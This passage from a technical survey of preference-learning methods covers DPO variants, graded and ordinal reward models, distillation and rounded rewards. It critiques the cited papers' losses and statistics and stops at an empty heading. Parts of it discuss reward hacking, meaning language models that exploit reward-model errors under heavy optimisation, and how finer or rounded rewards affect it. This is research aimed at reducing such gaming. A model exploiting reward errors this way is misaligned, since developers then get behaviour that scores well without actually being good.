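The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones, so the method amplifies close pairs and dampens easy ones. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, the weight is 1, which keeps such pairs from dominating training. Suppose judges compare the same two answers many times and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $c = 2$ at a reward gap of 0.3, the target with $\beta = 0.1$ is 6 instead of 3, and the odds of the preferred answer rise by a factor of 400 instead of 20. The dampening is much milder, because the weight never falls below one half when the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

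Amini and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign that a pair is important, for instance because one answer is toxic. Rho treats it as a sign that the pair is easy and that the model may overfit to it. The right interpretation depends on where the gap comes from. A reward model trained on wins gives large gaps to pairs with a predictable winner, even if the difference is trivial, whereas a quality score is meant to show how much the difference matters.

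The table shows the log-ratio gap that each loss favours for a pair with one recorded win, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | What the score gap does | Target for a gap of 0.05 | Target for a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Squared error on the score gap | sets the target | 0.5 | 3 |
| Soft labels, weighted average | sets the target | 0.5 | 3 |
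| Soft labels, geometric version | gives large gaps more weight | infinite | infinite |
| Offset DPO | sets the lead required of the winner | infinite | infinite |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | gives large gaps less weight | infinite | infinite |

Rho compared these weights with DPO, IPO and β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of training pairs. Each method was used to train a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Margin-adaptive DPO beat β-DPO, the next-best method, by about 5% in net win rate at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3% when sampling was most random. Amplifying close pairs produced most of the gain. Dampening easy pairs, which is meant to prevent overfitting, mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely next word. These results therefore give little reason to attribute the improvement to less over-optimisation.

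### Distillation from misleading data

Fisch and colleagues tested whether a continuous target helps when the training data contain a misleading pattern. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences between summaries, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its scores as true quality. Longer summaries won in 61% of the relabelled examples.

They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs from these data. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. Every label agreed with the oracle, but a model could still learn a false pattern from the way the pairs were selected. In the 20% set, for example, it could learn that short summaries are better, although the oracle tends to prefer long ones.

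On each set they trained models with DPO, IPO and several new methods:

- Distillation trained one reward model on the set's win/loss labels and matched the language model's implicit reward gaps to its scores.
- Ensemble distillation used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. For each small batch of examples, training matched whichever reward model was closest to the language model's current preferences. An extra penalty kept the language model near the reference model.
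- Pessimistic DPO added the same kind of penalty to the ordinary DPO loss, without any reward model.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that used distillation reached a significantly higher oracle score than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly outperformed DPO and IPO.

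The basic improvement over DPO did not require the ensemble, but the ensemble helped further when the data favoured short summaries. In those cases the language model mostly matched ensemble members with the opposite bias to its own training set. This advantage depended on the researchers knowing that length was the problem and building reward models with different length biases. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

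Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the penalty alone doesn't explain their success. The distillation methods, which vary the target from pair to pair, did better than IPO, which uses one fixed target. Whitfill and Slocum's experiments lacked this control.

It is less clear that the scores had to be continuous, because distillation also replaces each original label with the prediction of a reward model trained on all 30,000 pairs. Fisch and colleagues could have separated the two effects by converting the reward model's scores back into win/loss labels and training DPO or IPO on them, but they did not include that comparison. Their judges supplied only win/loss labels, so the benefit did not require collecting quality scores.

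The advantage nearly disappeared on a dataset of helpful conversations with no deliberate bias. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model used as the judge, preferred DPO's answers to the starting model's 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for the ensemble. In a direct comparison, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

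These experiments measure how good a model can become with each method, not how far its quality falls if training goes on too long. The researchers used a validation set to select models and settings, which would tend to remove runs that had passed their peak. They also tracked KL divergence in a separate analysis, but it doesn't show how quality changed as the divergence grew. In that analysis, adding the penalty to DPO and to distillation reduced the growth in KL divergence and slowed the fall in probability of both stored answers, so a finite target had evidently not been enough to prevent either.

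### Quality at a given KL divergence

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They scored continuations with a sentiment classifier and built preference pairs from those scores. They used DPO and offset DPO to train models on these pairs, then plotted each model's quality, measured by its average classifier score, against its KL divergence from the starting model.

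The comparison between methods used the runs on the Pareto front. A run is on the front if no other run has a higher score without a larger KL divergence. A second task was to steer the model away from toxic text.

| Task | Training pairs | Share of the Pareto front from offset DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive reviews | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive reviews | 10,000 | 100% |
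| Less toxic text | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 10,000 | 57% |

This is good evidence that the offset can achieve more for the same KL divergence, at least when the scores are exact. It agrees with the earlier calculation for the medical and spelling prompts. However, the shares don't show how large the advantage was.

A Pareto front also doesn't show over-optimisation. A model that has passed its peak has a lower score and a larger KL divergence than the model at the peak, so it can't be on the front. Two methods could have the same front even if one method's score fell slightly after its peak and the other's fell sharply.

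The same classifier also supplied the training scores and measured the results, so if it overrated exclamation marks, a model that used more of them would appear better. The experiment therefore tests how well each loss uses correct scores, but not how it handles the classifier's errors. In a third task, summarisation, Amini and colleagues set the offset from scores that people had given on a rating scale. Averaged over sampling temperatures, offset DPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did.

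### Continuous-utility DPO

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) apply quality scores to mathematical reasoning in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that a right-or-wrong label doesn't distinguish a solution with one arithmetic slip from one that makes no sense. A continuous score can give the first about 0.5 and the second about 0.2.

They took 450 problems from three collections: DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet. For each problem, a language model wrote eight solutions, one for each of eight strategies:

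- calculating directly
- working step by step
- reasoning backwards from the goal
- looking for an unusual method
- checking the result at every stage
- manipulating symbols
- trying numbers
- explaining the underlying concepts

A Qwen 2.5 judge model with 7 billion parameters then scored each of the 3,600 solutions from 0 to 1. Each score combined correctness, efficiency and coherence, with weights the model set itself. The scores correlated at 0.85 with measured quality and at 0.23 with length.

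Training had two phases. Phase 1 taught the model which strategy to use, by pairing the highest-scoring solution to each problem with each of the other seven, for a total of 3,150 pairs. Phase 2 aimed to improve how well the model carried out a strategy. The original model rewrote solutions that scored below 0.4, for up to five rounds, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if its score rose. They then formed another 2,680 pairs from the original and rewritten solutions.

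Most Phase 2 pairs must compare solutions that use different strategies, although the paper says they use the same one. About 74% of the pairs contain two original solutions, and each problem had only one original solution per strategy. The paper's list of common Phase 2 pairings also includes mixed-strategy pairs, such as numerical against step-by-step.

### Does the loss use the scores?

Mohsin and colleagues state that training makes the gap in implicit reward equal to the score gap. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a score gap of 0.3 would then give a finite log-ratio target of 3. But the loss printed in their paper is the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$, which uses the scores only to decide which solution is the winner and does not include the size of the gap.

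In their appendix, they derive the gradient of this loss with respect to the gap in implicit reward, $\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - 1$. The gradient is negative at every finite gap, so training always widens the gap. They then assert that, at the minimum, the model's predicted win rates must equal the logistic function of the score gaps. That would follow only if the wins in the data occurred at those rates.

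The claim would be true if each winner were drawn at random, so that a solution with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time. It would also be true if the loss included both outcomes weighted by those probabilities, as with soft labels. The pair construction does neither, because it keeps only pairs in which the higher-scoring solution wins. An overview figure mentions "utility-weighted DPO training", but neither the method nor the appendices define such a weight.

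Drawing labels at random would also conflict with the purpose of Phase 1, where, according to the paper, every pair reinforces the best strategy. The average score gap in Phase 1 is 0.214, and the logistic function of 0.214 is 0.55, so random drawing would label the worse solution as the winner in roughly 45% of pairs.

As printed, continuous-utility DPO trains on win/loss labels. The scores determine which solutions to pair, which of them wins and which to rewrite, but the loss doesn't include the score gap. Mohsin and colleagues report that the learned implicit reward is close to a linear function of the score, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. This doesn't establish that the reward matches the theory, because $R^2$ measures only how well the points fit a line, and the theory also requires that line to have a slope of 1.

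### How many comparisons a score replaces

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that scores reduce the data needed by a factor of order $K \log K$, where $K$ is the number of solutions per problem. They put this factor at about 24 for eight solutions. Scoring eight solutions takes eight judgments, and sorting the scores then gives the full ranking. For comparisons, they assume that pairs arrive at random and that training must wait until every pair has appeared at least once. This takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ comparisons, because many pairs repeat.

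The factor depends on that assumption. Eight solutions form only 28 pairs, so comparing each pair once takes 3.5 times as many judgments as scoring each solution. If each comparison can depend on earlier results, sorting needs only on the order of $K \log K$ comparisons, as the paper acknowledges. The advantage of scores then shrinks to a factor on the order of $\log K$, which is about 3 for eight solutions. The argument also covers only how fast a learner can recover the ranking, so it doesn't show that knowing the sizes of the gaps helps or that training on them is safer.

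The saving in the experiment was also smaller. The researchers used 5,830 of the 12,600 possible pairs, a reduction by a factor of 2.2. Much of this reduction came from comparing each problem's best solution with the others instead of comparing every pair. A team with win/loss labels could do the same after finding the best solution, which takes seven comparisons per problem.

### Accuracy compared with binary DPO

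The main results compare continuous-utility DPO with binary DPO on new problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved on the first attempt.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Binary DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 | 49.3 |
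| Continuous-utility DPO, Phase 1 only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 | 49.2 |
| Continuous-utility DPO, both phases | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

The full method scored 4.5 points higher than binary DPO on DeepMath and about 5 points higher on the other two collections. Six other models showed similar gains. The method also beat binary DPO by about 3 points on programming problems and on a test of causal reasoning. DeepMath answers can be checked, so the improvement there can't come only from learning what the judge scores highly.

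Averaged over the three collections, Phase 1 alone did slightly worse than binary DPO for all seven models, even though its pairs were chosen using the judge's scores. Phase 1 did teach the models to choose the strategy that the judge rated highest. DeepSeek-R1 chose that strategy 76% of the time, up from 44%, but the average share of problems it solved rose by less than one point.

Nearly all the advantage therefore came from Phase 2, which added rewritten solutions and a second round of training. Binary DPO seems to have had neither. Its pairs were probably different too, because the paper says binary DPO can't usefully compare two solutions that are both correct or both incorrect. So the experiment changes the pairs, the solutions and the training schedule along with the label. A fairer baseline would train binary DPO on the same pairs in the same two phases. If the printed loss is the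 one the researchers used, that baseline would be identical to their method.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. A 4.5-point lead on a 150-problem test set is about seven problems. The paper reports that all 21 comparisons with binary DPO, using three training runs each, are significant at a corrected threshold of 0.0024. But with three runs, even the largest reported test statistic, 18.6, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003, which is above that threshold. The untrained model's score of 64.2% is also puzzling because it comes from one deterministic run. On 150 problems, such a run could score 64.0% or 64.7%, but nothing in between.

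### When binary labels did better

A second experiment trained models with both methods on different fractions of the Phase 2 data. It measured win rates on held-out preference comparisons, which show how well each model learned the preferences, not whether it solved more problems. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of Phase 2 data | Binary DPO | Continuous-utility DPO |
|---|---|---|
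| 25% | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 100% | 56.4 | 58.9 |

Two other models showed the same crossover. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that binary labels give a stronger training signal when data are scarce, and that a model needs more examples to use fine distinctions. This explanation assumes that the loss contains those distinctions, but the loss printed in the paper does not.

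Amini and colleagues found the opposite, that the offset helped most when there were few pairs. But their smallest dataset had 5,000 pairs, whereas a quarter of the Phase 2 data is about 670. Their scores were also exact by construction, unlike those of the 7-billion-parameter judge. Neither crossover shows whether over-optimisation changed. Mohsin and colleagues also plotted win rate against training steps. Their method stayed ahead of the baseline, but they did not relate true quality to KL divergence.

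Noise in the judge's scores is a separate reason to train on the size of the gap. When the judge scored the same solutions five times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.087, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 for the difference between two scores. If these errors follow a bell curve, the judge would misorder two solutions about a third of the time when their true gap is 0.05, but less than 1% of the time when it is 0.3. About 43% of the Phase 2 pairs had a measured gap below 0.15. DPO treats these uncertain wins like any other win, whereas a loss that matched the score gap would give them small targets, so a mistaken label would do less harm.

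## Do reward models learn better from graded judgments than from wins?

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, but reward-model training tends to discard this. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 models. Annotators used four levels of preference, but the developers merged "significantly better" with "better" and dropped all pairs rated at the other two levels. Reward models that use the levels usually pick the better answer a little more often. Researchers have hardly tested whether these models are also harder to game.

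### Losses that use the levels

Meta's earlier Llama 2 (2023) added a margin $m$ to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version set the margin $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This applies the idea of offset DPO to a separate reward model, and here too the reward gap has no finite target. The margin improved the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart.

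*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" pair. The table shows the loss in three situations.

| Reward model's lead for the true winner | Judge's label | Wins only | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | much better ($m=3$) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | slightly better ($m=1$) | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
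| −3 | much better ($m=3$) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin penalises a correct ranking with too small a score gap as much as a wrong ranking of two similar answers, whereas the weight puts most of the loss on serious mistakes.

In both methods the developers choose the numbers for each level by hand. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, learns them from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to the reward gap $s = r_A - r_B$. Thresholds $\zeta$ divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each level, and the model's probability for level $k$ is

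$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s).$$

The loss is $-\log P$ of the level that the judge recorded. Suppose there are four levels with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, and A leads by 1. The model then assigns probabilities of 27% to "much better", 46% to "slightly better", 22% to "slightly worse" and 5% to "much worse". If the judge recorded "slightly better", the loss is 0.77, the minimum for that label with these thresholds. At a gap of 4 it rises to 2.29, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss for a win falls to 0.02. A "slightly better" label can therefore reduce an exaggerated gap, which a win label never does.

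This protection fails if the thresholds can move. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, once every training pair falls in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Doubling the rewards and thresholds in the example raises the probability of "slightly better" from 46% to 76%. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite values, as with DPO on one-sided wins. In their training runs, the thresholds and rewards kept growing unless the loss included a penalty on the size of the thresholds, $\lambda\sum\zeta^2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, both levelled off. The scale matters because doubling every reward changes the optimum of the RLHF objective in the same way as halving $\beta$.

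Direct regression needs no comparison at all. The reward model looks at one answer and predicts the rating $s$ that the judge gave it, with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2.$$

A reward model trained on ratings has a finite target, and its scores have a fixed meaning. If an answer is rated 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the squared-error loss is 0.25. The scores from Wang and colleagues' regression model mostly stay within the ratings' 0-to-4 range, while their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. The weakness of ratings is that two answers can get the same rating even when annotators prefer one of them. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

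### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Comparisons between these methods usually can't separate the effect of the label type from the effect of the data, because ratings and preferences come from different datasets. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same pairs of answers. Annotators first rated each answer, then chose which one they preferred and how strongly, on a three-level scale with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall, which left 7,118 pairs.

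They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Wins only | 91.5 |
| Preference strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preference strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then wins only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then strength as a margin | 93.0 |
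| Ratings, then strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little, as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Reward models trained on ratings and on weighted preferences score nearly the same, and both score more than a point higher than models trained on plain win/loss labels. Combining ratings with weighted preferences does better still, and exaggerating the change in the model's weights between the two stages of training raises the score to 94.1.

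Combining ratings with preferences seems to help because the preferences add new information, not just because there is a second round of training. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. Adding plain wins after the ratings did not help either.

These differences are small. A point corresponds to roughly 30 of the benchmark's prompts, and Wang and colleagues reported whichever of four checkpoints scored highest on the benchmark itself. Weights also don't reliably beat margins. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two on three smaller models, two datasets and two benchmarks, and weights did better in only seven of the twelve comparisons.

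### Why finer labels might need less data

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect reward models to learn better from graded judgments. They treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer answer A, so a win for A is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a loss is 0. They assume labels equal this share on average, however many levels the labels have. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Win/loss labels are then 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. With ties allowed, labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. Both average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. A label that always gave the exact share would have no variance.

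With the soft-label loss and unlimited data, all these schemes lead to the same reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that, with limited data, unbiased graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than win/loss labels. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the error on new examples. The theorem does not quantify how much graded labels reduce it.

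It also depends on what the levels mean. On average, "slightly better" would have to correspond to a particular share of people agreeing. Liu and colleagues suggest putting this in the instructions, for instance by defining "slightly better" as a preference that 75% of people share. Such a label would still measure how many people agree, not how much better the response is.

Their experiments used simulated labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five levels from that share. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on unfamiliar data from RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

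| Label | Llama 1B, familiar | Llama 1B, unfamiliar | Gemma 2B, familiar | Gemma 2B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win/loss | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact share | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Finer labels made almost no difference on familiar data but clearly helped on unfamiliar data. Adding a tie to the win/loss labels gave about 3.5 points on unfamiliar data, and going from those three levels to a continuous label gave another 1 to 2, so most of the benefit did not require a continuous scale.

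However, the experiment makes win/loss labels look worse than they are, because Liu and colleagues drew each winner at random. When the more popular answer had a true share of 60%, the label named the other answer 40% of the time. The finer labels were therefore less noisy as well as more detailed. The experiment does not include a judge who always named the more popular answer, which would have produced cleaner win/loss data.

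A second experiment kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. On familiar data, every mixture of ties and wins beat wins alone, by up to 1.7 points, but on unfamiliar data there was no consistent pattern. For Gemma, accuracy rose from 83.2% without ties to 84.9% with a quarter of pairs tied, then fell to 82.4% with three quarters tied. Training on only ties failed, because giving every answer the same reward fits that data perfectly.

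Ties had a much larger effect on confidence, which was measured by a loss on each model's predictions of the true shares. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Without ties, Gemma ranked 94% of familiar pairs correctly, but its loss was 6.48, which indicates huge reward gaps on pairs that should have had small ones. With a quarter of the pairs tied, its loss was 0.60. A tie has a finite target, a gap of zero, and apparently keeps the other gaps smaller too.

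### Learned thresholds and predicted ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with margins, weights and soft labels. Their best version of ordinal regression, which uses symmetric thresholds for "better" and "worse", had the highest overall score in seven of twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. On RewardBench, it scored 84.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, against 80.2% for the margin. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 76.8%, while soft labels did best at 80.7%. These tables include no reward model trained on wins alone.

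In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues compared the mistakes of a reward model trained by ordinal regression with those of a Bradley–Terry model trained on plain wins. On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors and the Bradley–Terry model made 433. When the ordinal model ranked the worse answer first, it scored that answer 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers argue that smaller errors should help in reinforcement learning, where confident errors do the most harm. But the two models use different scales. The penalty on thresholds shrinks all of the ordinal model's gaps, including the correct ones, so it would be fairer to measure each model's errors relative to its typical gap. A developer who lowered $\beta$ to make up for the smaller rewards would increase the effect of the errors again.

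*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model predict a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. If the two ratings are independent, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t),$$

and the loss is $-\log P$ for the answer that won. Suppose A is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, and B has a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being a 7. Then A wins with probability 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. The reward is the average predicted rating, here 7.5 for A and 5.8 for B. No reward gap can exceed 8, although the judges supplied only wins. The loss still pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1.

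On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this loss beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four benchmarks. The researchers then added labels, mainly from GPT-4o, that graded each answer as good, normal or bad. Training steered the predicted ratings for each answer towards the top, middle or bottom third of the scale, according to its label. The average over the benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9. Scores rose on two benchmarks, one of which uses tasks with checkable answers, and fell on the other two.

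Careful human labels helped more. Six experts graded 31,000 role-playing answers, and the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on these grades together with ordinary preference data. A Bradley–Terry model trained on wins scored 66.3 overall, and a version that weights pairs by the difference in grade scored 67.9. A model that predicts ratings scored 68.1 without the expert grades and 70.2 with them. Part of the overall score is how often the top-ranked answer is one that experts called good, so the test favours models trained on expert grades.

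### When continuous labels gave weak preferences

Yang, Klein and colleagues had the opposite problem in *RLCD* (2023), a paper on producing preference data automatically. Their preference model trained on continuous probability labels showed very weak preferences, and they tried binarised labels as an alternative.

The soft-label loss would produce this result whenever a judge's probabilities stay close to 50%. A label of 55% has a best-fitting reward gap of only 0.2, and rounding the label up to a win removes that limit. If the judge is underconfident and its 55% should be 90%, the small gaps understate real differences, and multiplying all rewards by a constant could restore much of the lost strength. If the answers are almost equal, the weak preference is correct and rounding it to a win adds false confidence. Continuous labels therefore require the judge's probabilities to be accurate,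 whereas win/loss labels only require it to pick the better answer.

### Accuracy and training against the reward

Apart from the RLCD case, these results show how well a reward model judges stored answers, which is a poor guide to what heavy training against it will produce. Liu and colleagues, Afsharrad and colleagues, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* do not report training a language model against their rewards.

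Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama against their best reward model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7% to 85.0%, and its answers became about a quarter longer. This shows that a reward model built from ratings and weighted preferences can be very useful. But they didn't train a language model against the version that used only wins, so we can't tell whether the graded labels made the reward model safer to optimise against. They also used another benchmark to help choose which checkpoint to keep, which would hide any later decline.

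DPO models trained on plain wins, margins and weights scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, all below the starting model. The uncertainty on each figure is almost 3 points, so the strength of preference made no detectable difference.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a larger effect with an unusual kind of label. Their method asks the judge which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether the medical correction matters more than the spelling correction. The reward gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

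$$-\log\sigma\big([r(x_s,y_s^+) - r(x_s,y_s^-)] - [r(x_w,y_w^+) - r(x_w,y_w^-)]\big).$$

Here $s$ marks the stronger pair and $w$ the weaker one, while plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected answers. If the medical pair has a gap of 0.5 and the spelling pair 0.8, the loss is 0.85. It drops to 0.11 when the medical gap reaches 3. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, since it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the spelling preference. Each judgment is still a choice between two options, but together the judgments show which improvements are larger.

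The experiments used DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels from the score gaps in UltraFeedback and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama. In "random" sampling, they paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. In "even" sampling, each preference was the stronger one equally often. They used UltraRM, a larger reward model, to compare the trained models' answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO.

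| Training signal | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only (plain DPO) | 71.2% | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score gap as a margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score gap as a weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preferences compared, even sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preferences compared, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The most accurate model wrote worse answers than two of the less accurate ones. Chittepu and colleagues found that it had learned to rank answers of similar quality correctly at the expense of pairs with a large difference, where mistakes matter more. Held-out accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it is a poor guide to how useful a model is, even leaving gaming aside.

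The table also includes a control that most of this literature lacks, a fixed margin that is the same whatever the size of the preference. This alone improved on plain DPO. Margins based on the score gap added another 6 points, so the sizes also helped. When GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences directly on a sample of 5,000, random sampling still led, with a win rate of 62.2% against 56.9% for the score-gap margin.

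This comes closer to testing for gaming than the other studies do, because a separate model, UltraRM, judged the answers. But UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share any errors in the training scores. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a different judge, random sampling beat plain DPO by less, scoring 14.2% to DPO's 11.7% after a correction for length. Chittepu and colleagues also compared models only at the end of training and did not plot quality against KL divergence, so their gains may not come from less over-optimisation.

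## In reinforcement learning, is a finer reward safer or easier to exploit?

Reinforcement learning can use a reward model's score unchanged, round it to a few levels, or reduce it to pass or fail. Rounding has limited reward hacking in several experiments, apparently because many small differences between rewards are errors. But it also removes real differences, and a language model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward.

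### Ranking answers that are equally good

Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a continuous reward almost never gives two answers the same score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that this is a serious weakness because the reward ranks answers that ought to tie, and training then moves the language model towards whatever feature happened to decide the ranking.

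Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because several players won a title that year. The table shows the rewards that Skywork V1, a popular open reward model, gave to seven answers. It also shows the weight each answer would get in the group-based training described earlier, with division by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely.

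| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 reward | Weight from that reward | Weight if correct = 1, wrong = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | +1.29 | +0.59 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | +1.24 | +0.59 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −0.35 | +0.59 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.81 | +0.59 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.75 | −1.46 |
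| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.11 | −1.46 |

Training on the Skywork rewards would make two correct answers less likely, and would lower Farah's probability more than that of Sock, who won nothing that year. About 60% of the variance in these rewards is between equally good answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures to separate this fault from ordinary ranking errors. Write $u$ for an answer's true quality, $r$ for its reward and $\varepsilon$ for a tolerance below which a reward gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that the reward puts a better answer clearly ahead:

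$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big).$$

Specificity is the chance that it treats equally good answers as equal:

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

With a tolerance of 3, they report a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% for Skywork V1 on the full Wimbledon example, which has one more correct answer. Most reward-model benchmarks test only pairs in which one answer is better, so they don't reveal low specificity.

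### When rounding loses nothing

Their main theorem assumes that true quality comes in a limited number of levels, because people can perceive only so many differences. It also assumes that the reward rises by a fixed amount $s$ per level, plus an error smaller than $s/2$ in either direction.

Suppose there are two levels and $s = 10$. Bad answers get rewards between −5 and 5, and good answers get rewards between 5 and 15. Every good answer outranks every bad one, so the reward model would get a perfect score on a normal benchmark. But two equally good answers might get rewards of 6 and 14, and training would favour the second. A threshold at 5 fixes this by giving every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, which makes both discriminative ability and specificity perfect.

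Ignoring small gaps in the continuous reward works less well than rounding it. If errors are spread evenly over their range, the continuous reward's average on the two measures is at most 5/6 at any tolerance. The rounded reward reaches 1 with the right threshold.

The theorem proves that a good threshold exists, but we still have to find it. If the threshold were 10 instead of 5, half the good answers would fall below it. Discriminative ability would drop to 50%, and half of all pairs of good answers would get different rewards. The right threshold also varies from prompt to prompt.

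Real errors don't have neat bounds either. Suppose they follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the distance between the two levels. The table shows how often each reward ranks a good answer above a bad one when the tolerance is zero.

| Reward | Good answer ahead | Tie | Bad answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Rounded at the midpoint | 71% | 27% | 2.5% |

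Rounding turns many correct rankings into ties, but it also removes two thirds of the reversed rankings and raises specificity from 0% to 73%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that rounding raises the average of the two measures for any amount of normally distributed error, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the distance between levels. That average weights lost and false distinctions equally, which may not be right for a given task.

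The assumption that quality has a limited number of levels suits a trivia question better than an essay. It also doesn't specify who decides whether two answers are equal. Some users might find a singles champion a more helpful answer than a doubles champion. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias, but a developer may want to keep some of them.

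### Grouping rewards by their uncertainty

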